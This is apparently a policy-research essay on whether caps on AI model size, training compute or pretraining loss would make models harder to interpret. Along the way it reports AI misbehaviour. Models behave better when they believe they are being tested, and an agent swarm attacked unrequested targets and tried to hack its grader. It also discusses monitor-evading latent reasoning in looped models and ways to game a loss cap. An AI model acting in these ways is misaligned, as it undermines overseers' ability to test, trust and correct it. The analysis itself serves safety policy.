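Counting only nonzero or active weights would protect readable designs, but it would also weaken the cap. Gao and colleagues' wider models were more capable than narrower ones with the same number of nonzero weights, and the experts that a token doesn't use can still store knowledge for other tokens. A rule on nonzero weights would also have to specify when to count them, since the weight-sparse models start training dense and reach their final sparsity only about halfway through.

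A loss cap would avoid this problem because it doesn't limit weights or computation. A developer that had reached the permitted loss could make the model any amount larger to make it more readable. The cost would still deter developers, but the cap wouldn't add to it.

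## How developers would build under different kinds of cap

Few laws or proposals limit the number of parameters directly. Most concern training compute, and the newest concern loss or how a company divides its computing power. The effect on interpretability therefore depends on what developers would build within these limits. They could train narrower models, but they would have several other options.

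### Thresholds that trigger duties

The main compute thresholds now in law impose duties on developers but don't limit what they may train. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a similar way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar treaty, under which crossing a compute threshold would lead to audits and oversight.

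Some developers might keep a model just under a threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Such laws could then act as weak caps, but only for developers who would rather give up the extra compute than take on the duties.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines mandatory standards above one computation threshold with a hard limit at a higher one.

### Proposals for real limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with a hard limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Their draft sets these rules:

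| Type of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Any | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Any | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of models that predate the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is lower than the compute used to train some models from 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, which might be too late.

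The draft also allows exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe. If a model designed to be readable needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, it might qualify for an exception, but the draft doesn't mention such models.

Pachocki's proposal concerns loss, which is the same as log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models went from a loss of about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and have since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

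Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be. Davidmanheim reports that several people quickly responded that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal. If the milestone for lifting the limit involved reading models' internals, and the capped models were harder to read, the limit would stay in force longer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to limit research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and cap the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, while the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

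This plan doesn't limit any single model. A hypothetical company whose chips perform 10²⁸ operations a year could still use 1.5 × 10²⁷ of them for one training run. The plan could make more compute available for interpretability research, but any work that also improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, so training a large, readable model that was also useful might count against the cap.

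### Ninety-one billion parameters or ten

A compute cap does not fix a model's size, because training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe a common rule of thumb that a model makes the best use of its training compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the total is 120N². Under MIRI's limit this gives

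N = √(10²⁴ ÷ 120) ≈ 91 billion parameters

and about 1.8 trillion training tokens. A developer could use the same compute to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens.

We can compare the results with the standard formula for loss, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, whose constants come from fitting many training runs. The table shows the loss predicted with the original constants from the 2022 Chinchilla study and with the different ones that Besiroglu and colleagues got when they tried to replicate it. To calculate the widths, we assume that every model has 80 layers.

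| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Width | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 0.56 trillion | 1.9 | 17,700 | 1.95 to 1.97 |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 9,800 | 1.92 to 1.96 |
| 30 billion | 5.6 trillion | 185 | 5,600 | 1.91 to 1.97 |
| 10 billion | 17 trillion | 1,670 | 3,200 | 1.93 to 2.01 |

Under the same cap, the largest model has 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and is more than five times as wide, but their predicted losses differ by only a few hundredths. The constants used to predict the losses come from older models, so the exact values matter less than the small differences between them. A developer who wanted a wide model could train one with little increase in loss. In practice, the 10-billion-parameter model would have fewer than 80 layers, so it would be somewhat wider than the table shows.

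But most developers would have a reason to choose a smaller model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 10-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth as much computation to run as the 91-billion-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues note that developers already train small models for much longer than the rule of thumb suggests because of such savings. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

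Developers could therefore respond to a compute cap by building much smaller models that are nearly as capable. The objection to caps is most plausible in this case, though the cost of running models pushes developers toward smaller models even without a cap.

A parameter cap leaves them less choice. If it limited a model to 10 billion parameters but didn't limit compute, a developer could train the model on as much text as was available. It could also store the weights more precisely. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained with fewer bits per weight performs like one with fewer parameters:

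effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. The benefit of each extra bit shrinks quickly, so high precision can't make up for a much lower parameter count. This fits with Morris and colleagues' finding that going from 16 to 32 bits raised memory capacity by only about 9%.

### Training a small model for longer

Kumar and colleagues also found that longer training makes a model more sensitive to quantization. They trained 465 models at different sizes and precisions, on up to 26 billion tokens. They then rounded the weights of finished models to fewer bits and measured how much the loss rose. The increase, δ, followed this pattern:

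δ = constant × (D^γ₁ ÷ N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

where P is now the number of bits left after rounding. The exponents γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. In the worked example, the 10-billion-parameter model has about 83 times as many tokens per parameter as the 91-billion-parameter one. If both exponents were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, quantization would raise its loss by about nine times as much. For a heavily quantized model, training on additional text can eventually do more harm than good.

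Kumar and colleagues suggest that models compress more information into their weights as they train on more text, so disturbing the weights destroys more of it. This resembles the objection to caps, but the experiments measured only loss. Weights could hold more information and be easier to damage without the features they produce overlapping any more than before. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

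The result matters more directly to developers who label the features of a full-precision model and then release a quantized version. Duan found that many features degrade under quantization even when perplexity hardly changes. If quantization degrades features more in heavily trained models, milder quantization might make the original labels unreliable, though nobody seems to have measured this.

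More text might also make features easier to understand. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained Elhage and colleagues' toy model on a limited number of examples. Each example could contain any of 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time. The network had to compress the examples into two dimensions, so the researchers could plot everything it stored.

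The result depended on the number of training examples:

- With few examples, the network memorized each one. The examples formed a neat polygon, but the feature directions looked like a random scatter.
- With many examples, the network learned five of the features and arranged them as a pentagon, largely ignoring the rest.
- In between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern.

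Error on new examples rose in the intermediate range before falling again, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues also varied the network's width and found combinations where either more data or more width made the results worse. Two other researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the overall pattern, though in Jermyn's version the transition to general features needed more examples.

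An interpretability researcher would much prefer the network that learned general features, because a direction for "is written in French" helps explain the model's behaviour on far more texts than a direction for one memorized passage. If language models behave the same way, training a small model on ten times as much text could make it easier to understand.

Jermyn also found that networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data. By that rough rule, training on more text would help a model learn rarer features. A feature that occurs once in 500 billion tokens would appear about 4 times in 1.8 trillion tokens and 33 times in 17 trillion. A small model trained on more text might therefore learn a larger number of useful features but have less space to represent them. The toy network dropped nearly all of its features instead of fitting them into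 the space it had, but it had only two dimensions, so larger models may not behave the same way.

The benefit also depends on new text. If a developer ran out of it and repeated some passages, the model might memorize them. When Jermyn repeated some examples many times, the toy network memorized them, and each took the place of a general feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network learned none of the five features it would otherwise have learned. The number of repeats it took for the network to memorize an example grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, so occasional duplicates in a very large dataset may do little harm.

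Gao and colleagues found that longer training generally made the circuits of weight-sparse models larger. The toy result is compatible with this finding because it concerns which features a network learns, while theirs concerns how many connections a task uses.

### Teachers and experts

Distillation is another option, though studies disagree about whether it packs features more tightly or produces a cleaner set. Its usefulness would depend on the wording of the cap. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using models that predate it, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so these could serve as teachers unless the list of approved methods ruled that out. But a teacher with 400 billion parameters that wrote one trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is most of the permitted total. The draft limits processes that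 change a model's parameters, and it isn't clear whether this covers the computation a teacher uses to write text.

A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters on each token, so a developer can add parameters without increasing compute in proportion. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that a model using an eighth of its parameters on each token should train on about 60 tokens for each active parameter. Under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, that ratio gives about 53 billion active parameters, 420 billion total parameters and 3.2 trillion training tokens. The model would have more than four times as many parameters as the 91-billion-parameter dense model trained with the same compute.

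A compute cap could therefore lead developers to build models with more parameters. If neurons in experts are usually cleaner, as Herbst and colleagues found, these models might be less entangled, though they would also have more neurons to study.

### Running the same layers more than once

Developers could use looped models to keep a model wide under a parameter cap. A looped transformer passes each token through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation without storing more weights.

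A model's parameter count is roughly 12 × layers × width², so an ordinary model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 8 billion parameters. A model of the same width that runs 10 layers four times does a similar amount of computation with only 2 billion. Cutting the ordinary model to 2 billion parameters while keeping 40 separate layers would reduce its width to 2,048. Looping therefore avoids the narrowing that the objection to caps assumes.

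Looping doesn't help under a compute cap, because every pass through the block counts. It also makes a model somewhat less capable than one with separate weights, because reused weights can't specialize as much. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, was 2 to 3 times as parameter-efficient as ordinary models. Looping four times may therefore not match a model with four times as many parameters.

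Research on the internals of these models is recent and limited. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the activations in many of them settle into a fixed cycle, and that each pass through the block repeats the stages of processing that a comparable ordinary model goes through once over its whole depth. If a layer's activations are similar on every pass, one sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be enough to interpret them all, and researchers would have fewer separate layers to study.

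This may not work for every looped model. In unstable ones, the stages of processing drifted from pass to pass and broke down when the model ran more passes than it had in training. An SAE that worked on early passes could then fail on later ones.

Looped circuits could also be harder to test. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that later layers in looped models did more of the essential computation than later layers in ordinary ones, and that fully looped models were less robust to changes in their layers, such as reordering. Switching off a neuron in a looped model also removes it from every pass unless the researcher intervenes on a single pass, so one test can mix several effects.

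In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models with five interpretability methods and described the analysis of such models as still in its infancy. Some of the models receive the prompt again on every pass, while others must carry it in their activations. Those that carry the prompt have to keep more information in the same space, which might add to crowding.

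Looping could also weaken oversight that relies on reading a model's written reasoning. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that looped models can do extra computation in their activations instead of writing longer reasoning, which would leave less for people to read.

### Gains that a loss cap doesn't count

Developers could respond to a cap on pretraining loss by doing more reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable.

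Anthropic's ability scores show the same problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.904 or slightly less for OpenAI's o3 and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. A loss cap would therefore stop GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scores 149 on ability and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan argues that a cap on loss would be incomplete. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that companies would switch to smaller pretrained models and train them more heavily afterwards. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan expects this shift to increase the risk that models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

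Kaplan's concern is about behaviour, and the effect on interpretability could differ. Shi, Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed features much less than training on worked solutions did, so a developer who relied on reinforcement learning might leave most existing SAE labels usable. But their study trained on a modest set of problems, and far heavier reinforcement learning could change features much more.

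In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a loss cap but consider it weaker than other ways to slow AI. They think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also describe how a company could cheat by building a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear to comply.

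An auditor would easily spot that trick, but a company might hide abilities in subtler ways. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out any hidden abilities. Interpretability tools might help, since a model that had learned something without showing it in its predictions would still need to represent it internally. That representation would be harder to find if the company had also chosen a small, crowded model.

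Developers could also use more computation each time they run a model, by letting it work for longer or running several copies. The limits on training compute or loss don't directly prevent this. With the computation that the 91-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses for one token, a developer could get about nine from the 10-billion-parameter model. The weights stay the same however long the model runs, so its features don't become more entangled, but there is more activity to monitor. If a monitor raised false alarms at the same rate per token on both models, it would raise about nine times as many on an answer from the smaller model that used as much computation as the larger model's answer.

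### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. At the threefold rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run three years from now would match a 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run today.

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", which suggests that progress has been rapid. According to backslashN, the figure includes training after pretraining. Vladimir_Nesov points out that the strongest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

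IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may miss some capable models, and says the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on that threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

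Progress of this kind can make models smaller even without a cap. If a developer kept to 20 training tokens per parameter, the parameter count would be proportional to the square root of training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability then fell threefold each year, a model with that ability would shrink by a factor of about 1.7 each year, or 5.2 over three years. At constant depth, its width would fall by a factor of 2.3 over the same three years. Under a fixed cap, developers would more likely keep the size the same and make the model more capable.

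In either case, a model of a given size becomes more capable over time. Whether that makes its features more crowded depends on where the extra ability comes from. A better training method could help a model drop useless features, or it could lead the same features to take part in more computations. Li's tests suggest that newer models don't store more obscure facts than older models of the same size, so crowding from that source, at least, may not be increasing.

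To hold abilities steady, a compute cap would have to fall over time, or governments would have to restrict research on better methods as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check such restrictions. It notes that testing new ideas takes compute and that few people can advance the most capable models, which should make research easier to monitor. But AI systems are likely to automate more of this research, so the small number of human experts may limit it less.

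If research were unrestricted, developers could keep improving their methods without using them in larger models. Larsen and colleagues warn that the unused improvements could leak or be stolen, or could cause a sudden jump in ability if a company broke the cap or regulators relaxed it. Such a jump would give interpretability researchers little time to adapt their tools to the new models.

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research, and its list of approved methods covers model architectures. This could help interpretability researchers, because tools and labels would stay useful for longer if models changed less. However, the list would also apply to readable designs, so a developer could train a weight-sparse transformer with more than 10²² FLOP only if the treaty's technical body had approved that design.

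## Weighing lower risk against lost transparency

A cap that makes models harder to read could still make people safer, as long as it removes more danger than the weakened tools let through. To compare the two effects, let c be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and d the chance that interpretability catches a dangerous flaw in time. If everything else stays the same, the remaining risk is proportional to c(1 − d). Write c′ and d′ for the same chances under a cap. The cap lowers the risk if

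c′(1 − d′) < c(1 − d)

To make up for the lost interpretability, c therefore has to fall by more than this fraction of its original value:

(d − d′) ÷ (1 − d′)

Suppose, for illustration, that interpretability would catch half of all dangerous flaws without a cap and 40% with one. The cap then raises the share missed from 50% to 60%, so it lowers the risk only if it cuts c by more than about 17%. If c falls from 10% to 7%, the risk falls from 5% to 4.2%, but if c falls only to 9.5%, the risk rises to 5.7%.

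The required cut depends heavily on how well the tools worked before the cap. In each row of this table, the cap reduces the share of flaws the tools catch by a fifth.

| Flaws caught without a cap (d) | Flaws caught with a cap (d′) | Cut in c needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 90% | 72% | 64% |

When d is small, a cap can't take away much protection. Even if it made the tools useless, it would still reduce the risk as long as it lowered c by a larger percentage than d. At a d of 5%, for example, a 6% cut in c would be enough. But when the tools catch 90% of flaws, losing a fifth of their power nearly triples the share they miss, from 10% to 28%.

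The objection to caps is strongest when a cap barely lowers c. If developers recover all the lost ability by training a small model for longer or with more reinforcement learning, c stays the same, and any fall in d makes matters worse.

The formula also treats interpretability as separate from other safeguards, although they may catch many of the same flaws. Suppose testers who watch what models do would find 80 of 100 dangerous flaws, and interpretability would find 50, including 45 that the testers would also find. Interpretability then adds only 5 of the 20 flaws that testing missed, so d should be 25% in the formula. A flaw counts as caught only if the developer acts on it.

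### What interpretability catches today

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In an earlier essay, he writes that developers now find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trial and error. He suggests that better interpretability tools might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

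Those are hopes for future tools. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say it's unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. They also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model can create false confidence.

In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's internal readouts connect a state, such as treating the situation as a test, to what the model does. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

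A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so reading its output would miss some cases. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The tools gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests less, which is useful but doesn't amount to catching a dangerous flaw.

Other evidence suggests that behavioural tests are becoming less reliable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If models increasingly behave well only when they believe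 someone is testing them, behavioural tests will miss more flaws, and more will be left for interpretability methods to detect.

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, predicts that the main forms of alignment auditing will degrade further and that models will become more aware of their evaluation and training.

Some of the most important warnings so far have come from models' behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It did not mention any finding about the models' internals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the most serious incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack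 the program that graded them.

Current tools also can't rule out a flaw they fail to find, because researchers usually can't say how much the activity an SAE misses could affect behaviour. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using methods from physics to put an upper bound on that effect, but it is a research agenda, so developers don't yet have such guarantees.

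This evidence suggests that interpretability currently catches few dangerous flaws that other checks would miss, though it doesn't give a value for d. If d is around 10%, a cap that lowers c by more than a few percent is worth some loss of transparency. The objection would become much stronger if interpretability tools improved, particularly if behavioural tests got worse at the same time.

### How a cap could help researchers

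Smaller models require less hardware to study. In the earlier example, a developer could train either a 91-billion-parameter model or a 10-billion-parameter model with 10²⁴ FLOP. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model takes up 182 gigabytes, so running it requires at least three AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller model takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end gaming card. The smaller model's layers are also about a third as wide, so an SAE for one layer would have about a ninth as many weights.

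University groups and independent researchers would benefit most from these savings, and they might find flaws that the developer had missed. But a cap would help them mainly if developers also gave them access to their models' internals. Outsiders can't examine the internals of even a very small model if the developer keeps its weights private, while anyone who can rent enough chips can study a large model with public weights.

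A cap could also give interpretability research time to catch up. Amodei says current models can teach us an almost endless amount about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, and they spent that time on alignment.

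Extra time could eventually make up for a loss of interpretability. Suppose a cap lowers d from 50% to 40%, but research on the capped models then raises it by 5 percentage points a year. After two years, d is back to 50%, and any reduction in c that the cap still provides no longer comes with a lower d. Without a cap, researchers would also improve their tools, but they would have to keep adapting them to more capable models.

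The gain depends on how low the cap is. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A cap far below today's frontier could create the same problem if researchers could study only newly trained models. The problem would matter less if they could still study stronger models from before the cap, which MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using.

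Models could also keep changing under a cap on size or pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the extra time to find better ways to train models. Interpretability researchers would then still have to study changing models. Lorica plans to watch whether people get better at monitoring AI systems in 2027. Supporters of a cap would need such evidence, because extra time makes models safer only if researchers use it well.

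### What a cap could cost

There seems to be no well-known, extended argument that caps would make models harder to interpret. *Interpretability isn't free*, a forum post, comes close by arguing that untangling the concepts a model holds in superposition without losing performance would require a larger model, and that no method for doing this was yet known. If so, a size cap would rule out one possible way to make models easier to interpret.

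But the same post gives a reason to doubt that lifting a cap would help much. Training rewards a model for dividing concepts ever more finely, since each division lowers the loss a little, so a larger model might just use its extra neurons for finer concepts. Because the number of useful concepts has no natural limit, adding neurons can't by itself stop neurons from responding to several of them.

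In 2023, some critics opposed caps for other reasons. Willison (2023) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who called caps on size or compute pointless and compared them to limits on the number of transistors in electronics. The quoted passage doesn't mention interpretability.

A more common concern is that unused improvements in algorithms could build up under a cap, causing a sudden jump in ability if a government then lifted the cap. One participant in an exchange in *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that companies neglect efficiency while they can still add compute, so a limit would push them to find savings they had overlooked, some of which would also work at larger scale. The author doubts this because it is hard to see why companies would look for better algorithms only when they couldn't scale up.

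Improvements that work best at large scale could make the jump bigger when a cap is lifted. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements lowered pretraining loss by more when developers used more compute. Under a compute cap, such a method might look only slightly better than the old one but prove far more valuable once the cap was gone. However, researchers working at small scale might never notice that these methods were worth keeping, in which case fewer would accumulate.

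Larsen and colleagues reply that a build-up makes a cap harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time the cap gained. They add that the jump might never come, because the cap could stay in place or governments could lift it gradually. Lifting it gradually would also let interpretability researchers test their tools on a slightly stronger model each time.

Developers could also respond to caps by changing their methods in ways that barely affect c. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Jared Kaplan's concern that a company could adjust its training to make the pretraining loss look worse without weakening the model. Kaplan thinks avoiding a loss cap this way would cost almost nothing. The model could stay as wide as before, so its features might be no more crowded, but the cap would achieve nothing.

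Better measurement could reduce this problem. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice the worst attempts to game a loss cap, and the industry could then improve the standard. They also think that missing the gains from later training makes a loss cap incomplete but not harmful.

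The remaining drawback is that caps would limit models that developers design to be readable. A compute cap would especially restrict weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Guide Labs found that, in models like its own, greater size improves the separation of concepts, while more data brings the model's internal representations closer in meaning to the human labels. A parameter cap would therefore reduce separation, though a developer could still get closer to the labels by using more text. Under a compute cap, improving one would mean giving up some of the other.

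However, competition already discourages inefficient designs. Even without a cap, a company that used a hundred times as much compute to make its model readable would quickly fall behind its rivals. A loss cap might make readability easier to pursue, because once its rivals had also reached the limit, a company could use spare compute on readability without falling behind them on loss.

### Rules that leave room for readable models

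Policymakers could try to reduce a cap's effect on interpretability. If the cap limits parameters, they could count only nonzero weights, which would spare weight-sparse models but loosen the cap. This wouldn't help under a compute cap, which puts such models at the greatest disadvantage.

Exempting compute spent on interpretability would cover more kinds of work, though most SAE research uses so little compute that it hardly needs the exemption. Suppose a developer trained an SAE on every layer of the 91-billion-parameter model, with 16 directions per dimension and 500 million tokens of text. By the usual rules for counting operations, running the model and training all 80 SAEs would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the model's training compute. Even with 16 times as much text, the work would take about 1.3% of the training compute.

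An exemption would matter much more for training a new readable model from scratch, but this is also where a company could most easily abuse it, by calling an ordinary training run interpretability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which proposes a definition of the work that a limit should cover. They exempt narrow safety work but would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research outside the limit. They say regulators could drop the exemption if it proved too hard to judge. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so most SAE research would probably be unaffected either way.

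Regulators could require companies to publish research instead of judging whether it counts as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) suggests that companies spend at least 25% of their compute on work whose code and outputs they publish, with limited exceptions. At least another 70% would go to running models for outside users. A company could still do capabilities research in the published share, but its rivals would see the results, so it would have less reason to.

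For a company whose chips perform 10²⁸ operations a year, the published share would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If weight-sparse models still needed the estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones at that scale, this would be enough to train one about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But nobody has yet trained a readable weight-sparse model anywhere near that size. Publishing a capable model's weights could also make it easier to misuse, so regulators might have to exempt such models.

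A cap could also come with a duty to give researchers access to each model and to the tools for studying it, such as SAEs and their labels. Under Amodei's plan, which already includes part of this, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. Evaluators with the right tools could investigate questions the company had left open, such as how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. This duty wouldn't require a larger model or weaken the cap, and it would help even if capped models turned out to be no harder to interpret. However, Barez and colleagues list malicious use among the risks of interpretability research, which is a reason to give some tools only to trusted evaluators.

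All these remedies add something to a cap on size, compute or loss. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal system would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require, for example, that the company create less than a 1% existential risk per month. That example is far from strict, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Still, the system would give companies a reason to agree on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their assessed risk.

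In the formula, such a rule limits c(1 − d) instead of c alone. If the limit were 5%, a model with a c of 20% would need a d of at least 75%, while a model with a c of 6% would need only about 17%. A developer could comply by building a weaker model or a more readable one. Mack and colleagues' readable design costs 8 to 14 times as much as an ordinary model, which is close to the tenfold loss of efficiency that Lifland and colleagues have in mind. Weight-sparse models would still be far more expensive.

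Assessors would have to estimate both numbers, which would be difficult. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this system would take longer to prepare than simpler rules, and that it is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government because risk assessment is subjective. Estimating d would be especially hard, because assessors know least about the flaws that the tools miss. Without guarantees like those Greenspan and colleagues hope to develop, assessors might give a model little credit for being readable, and developers would then have little reason to make their models readable.
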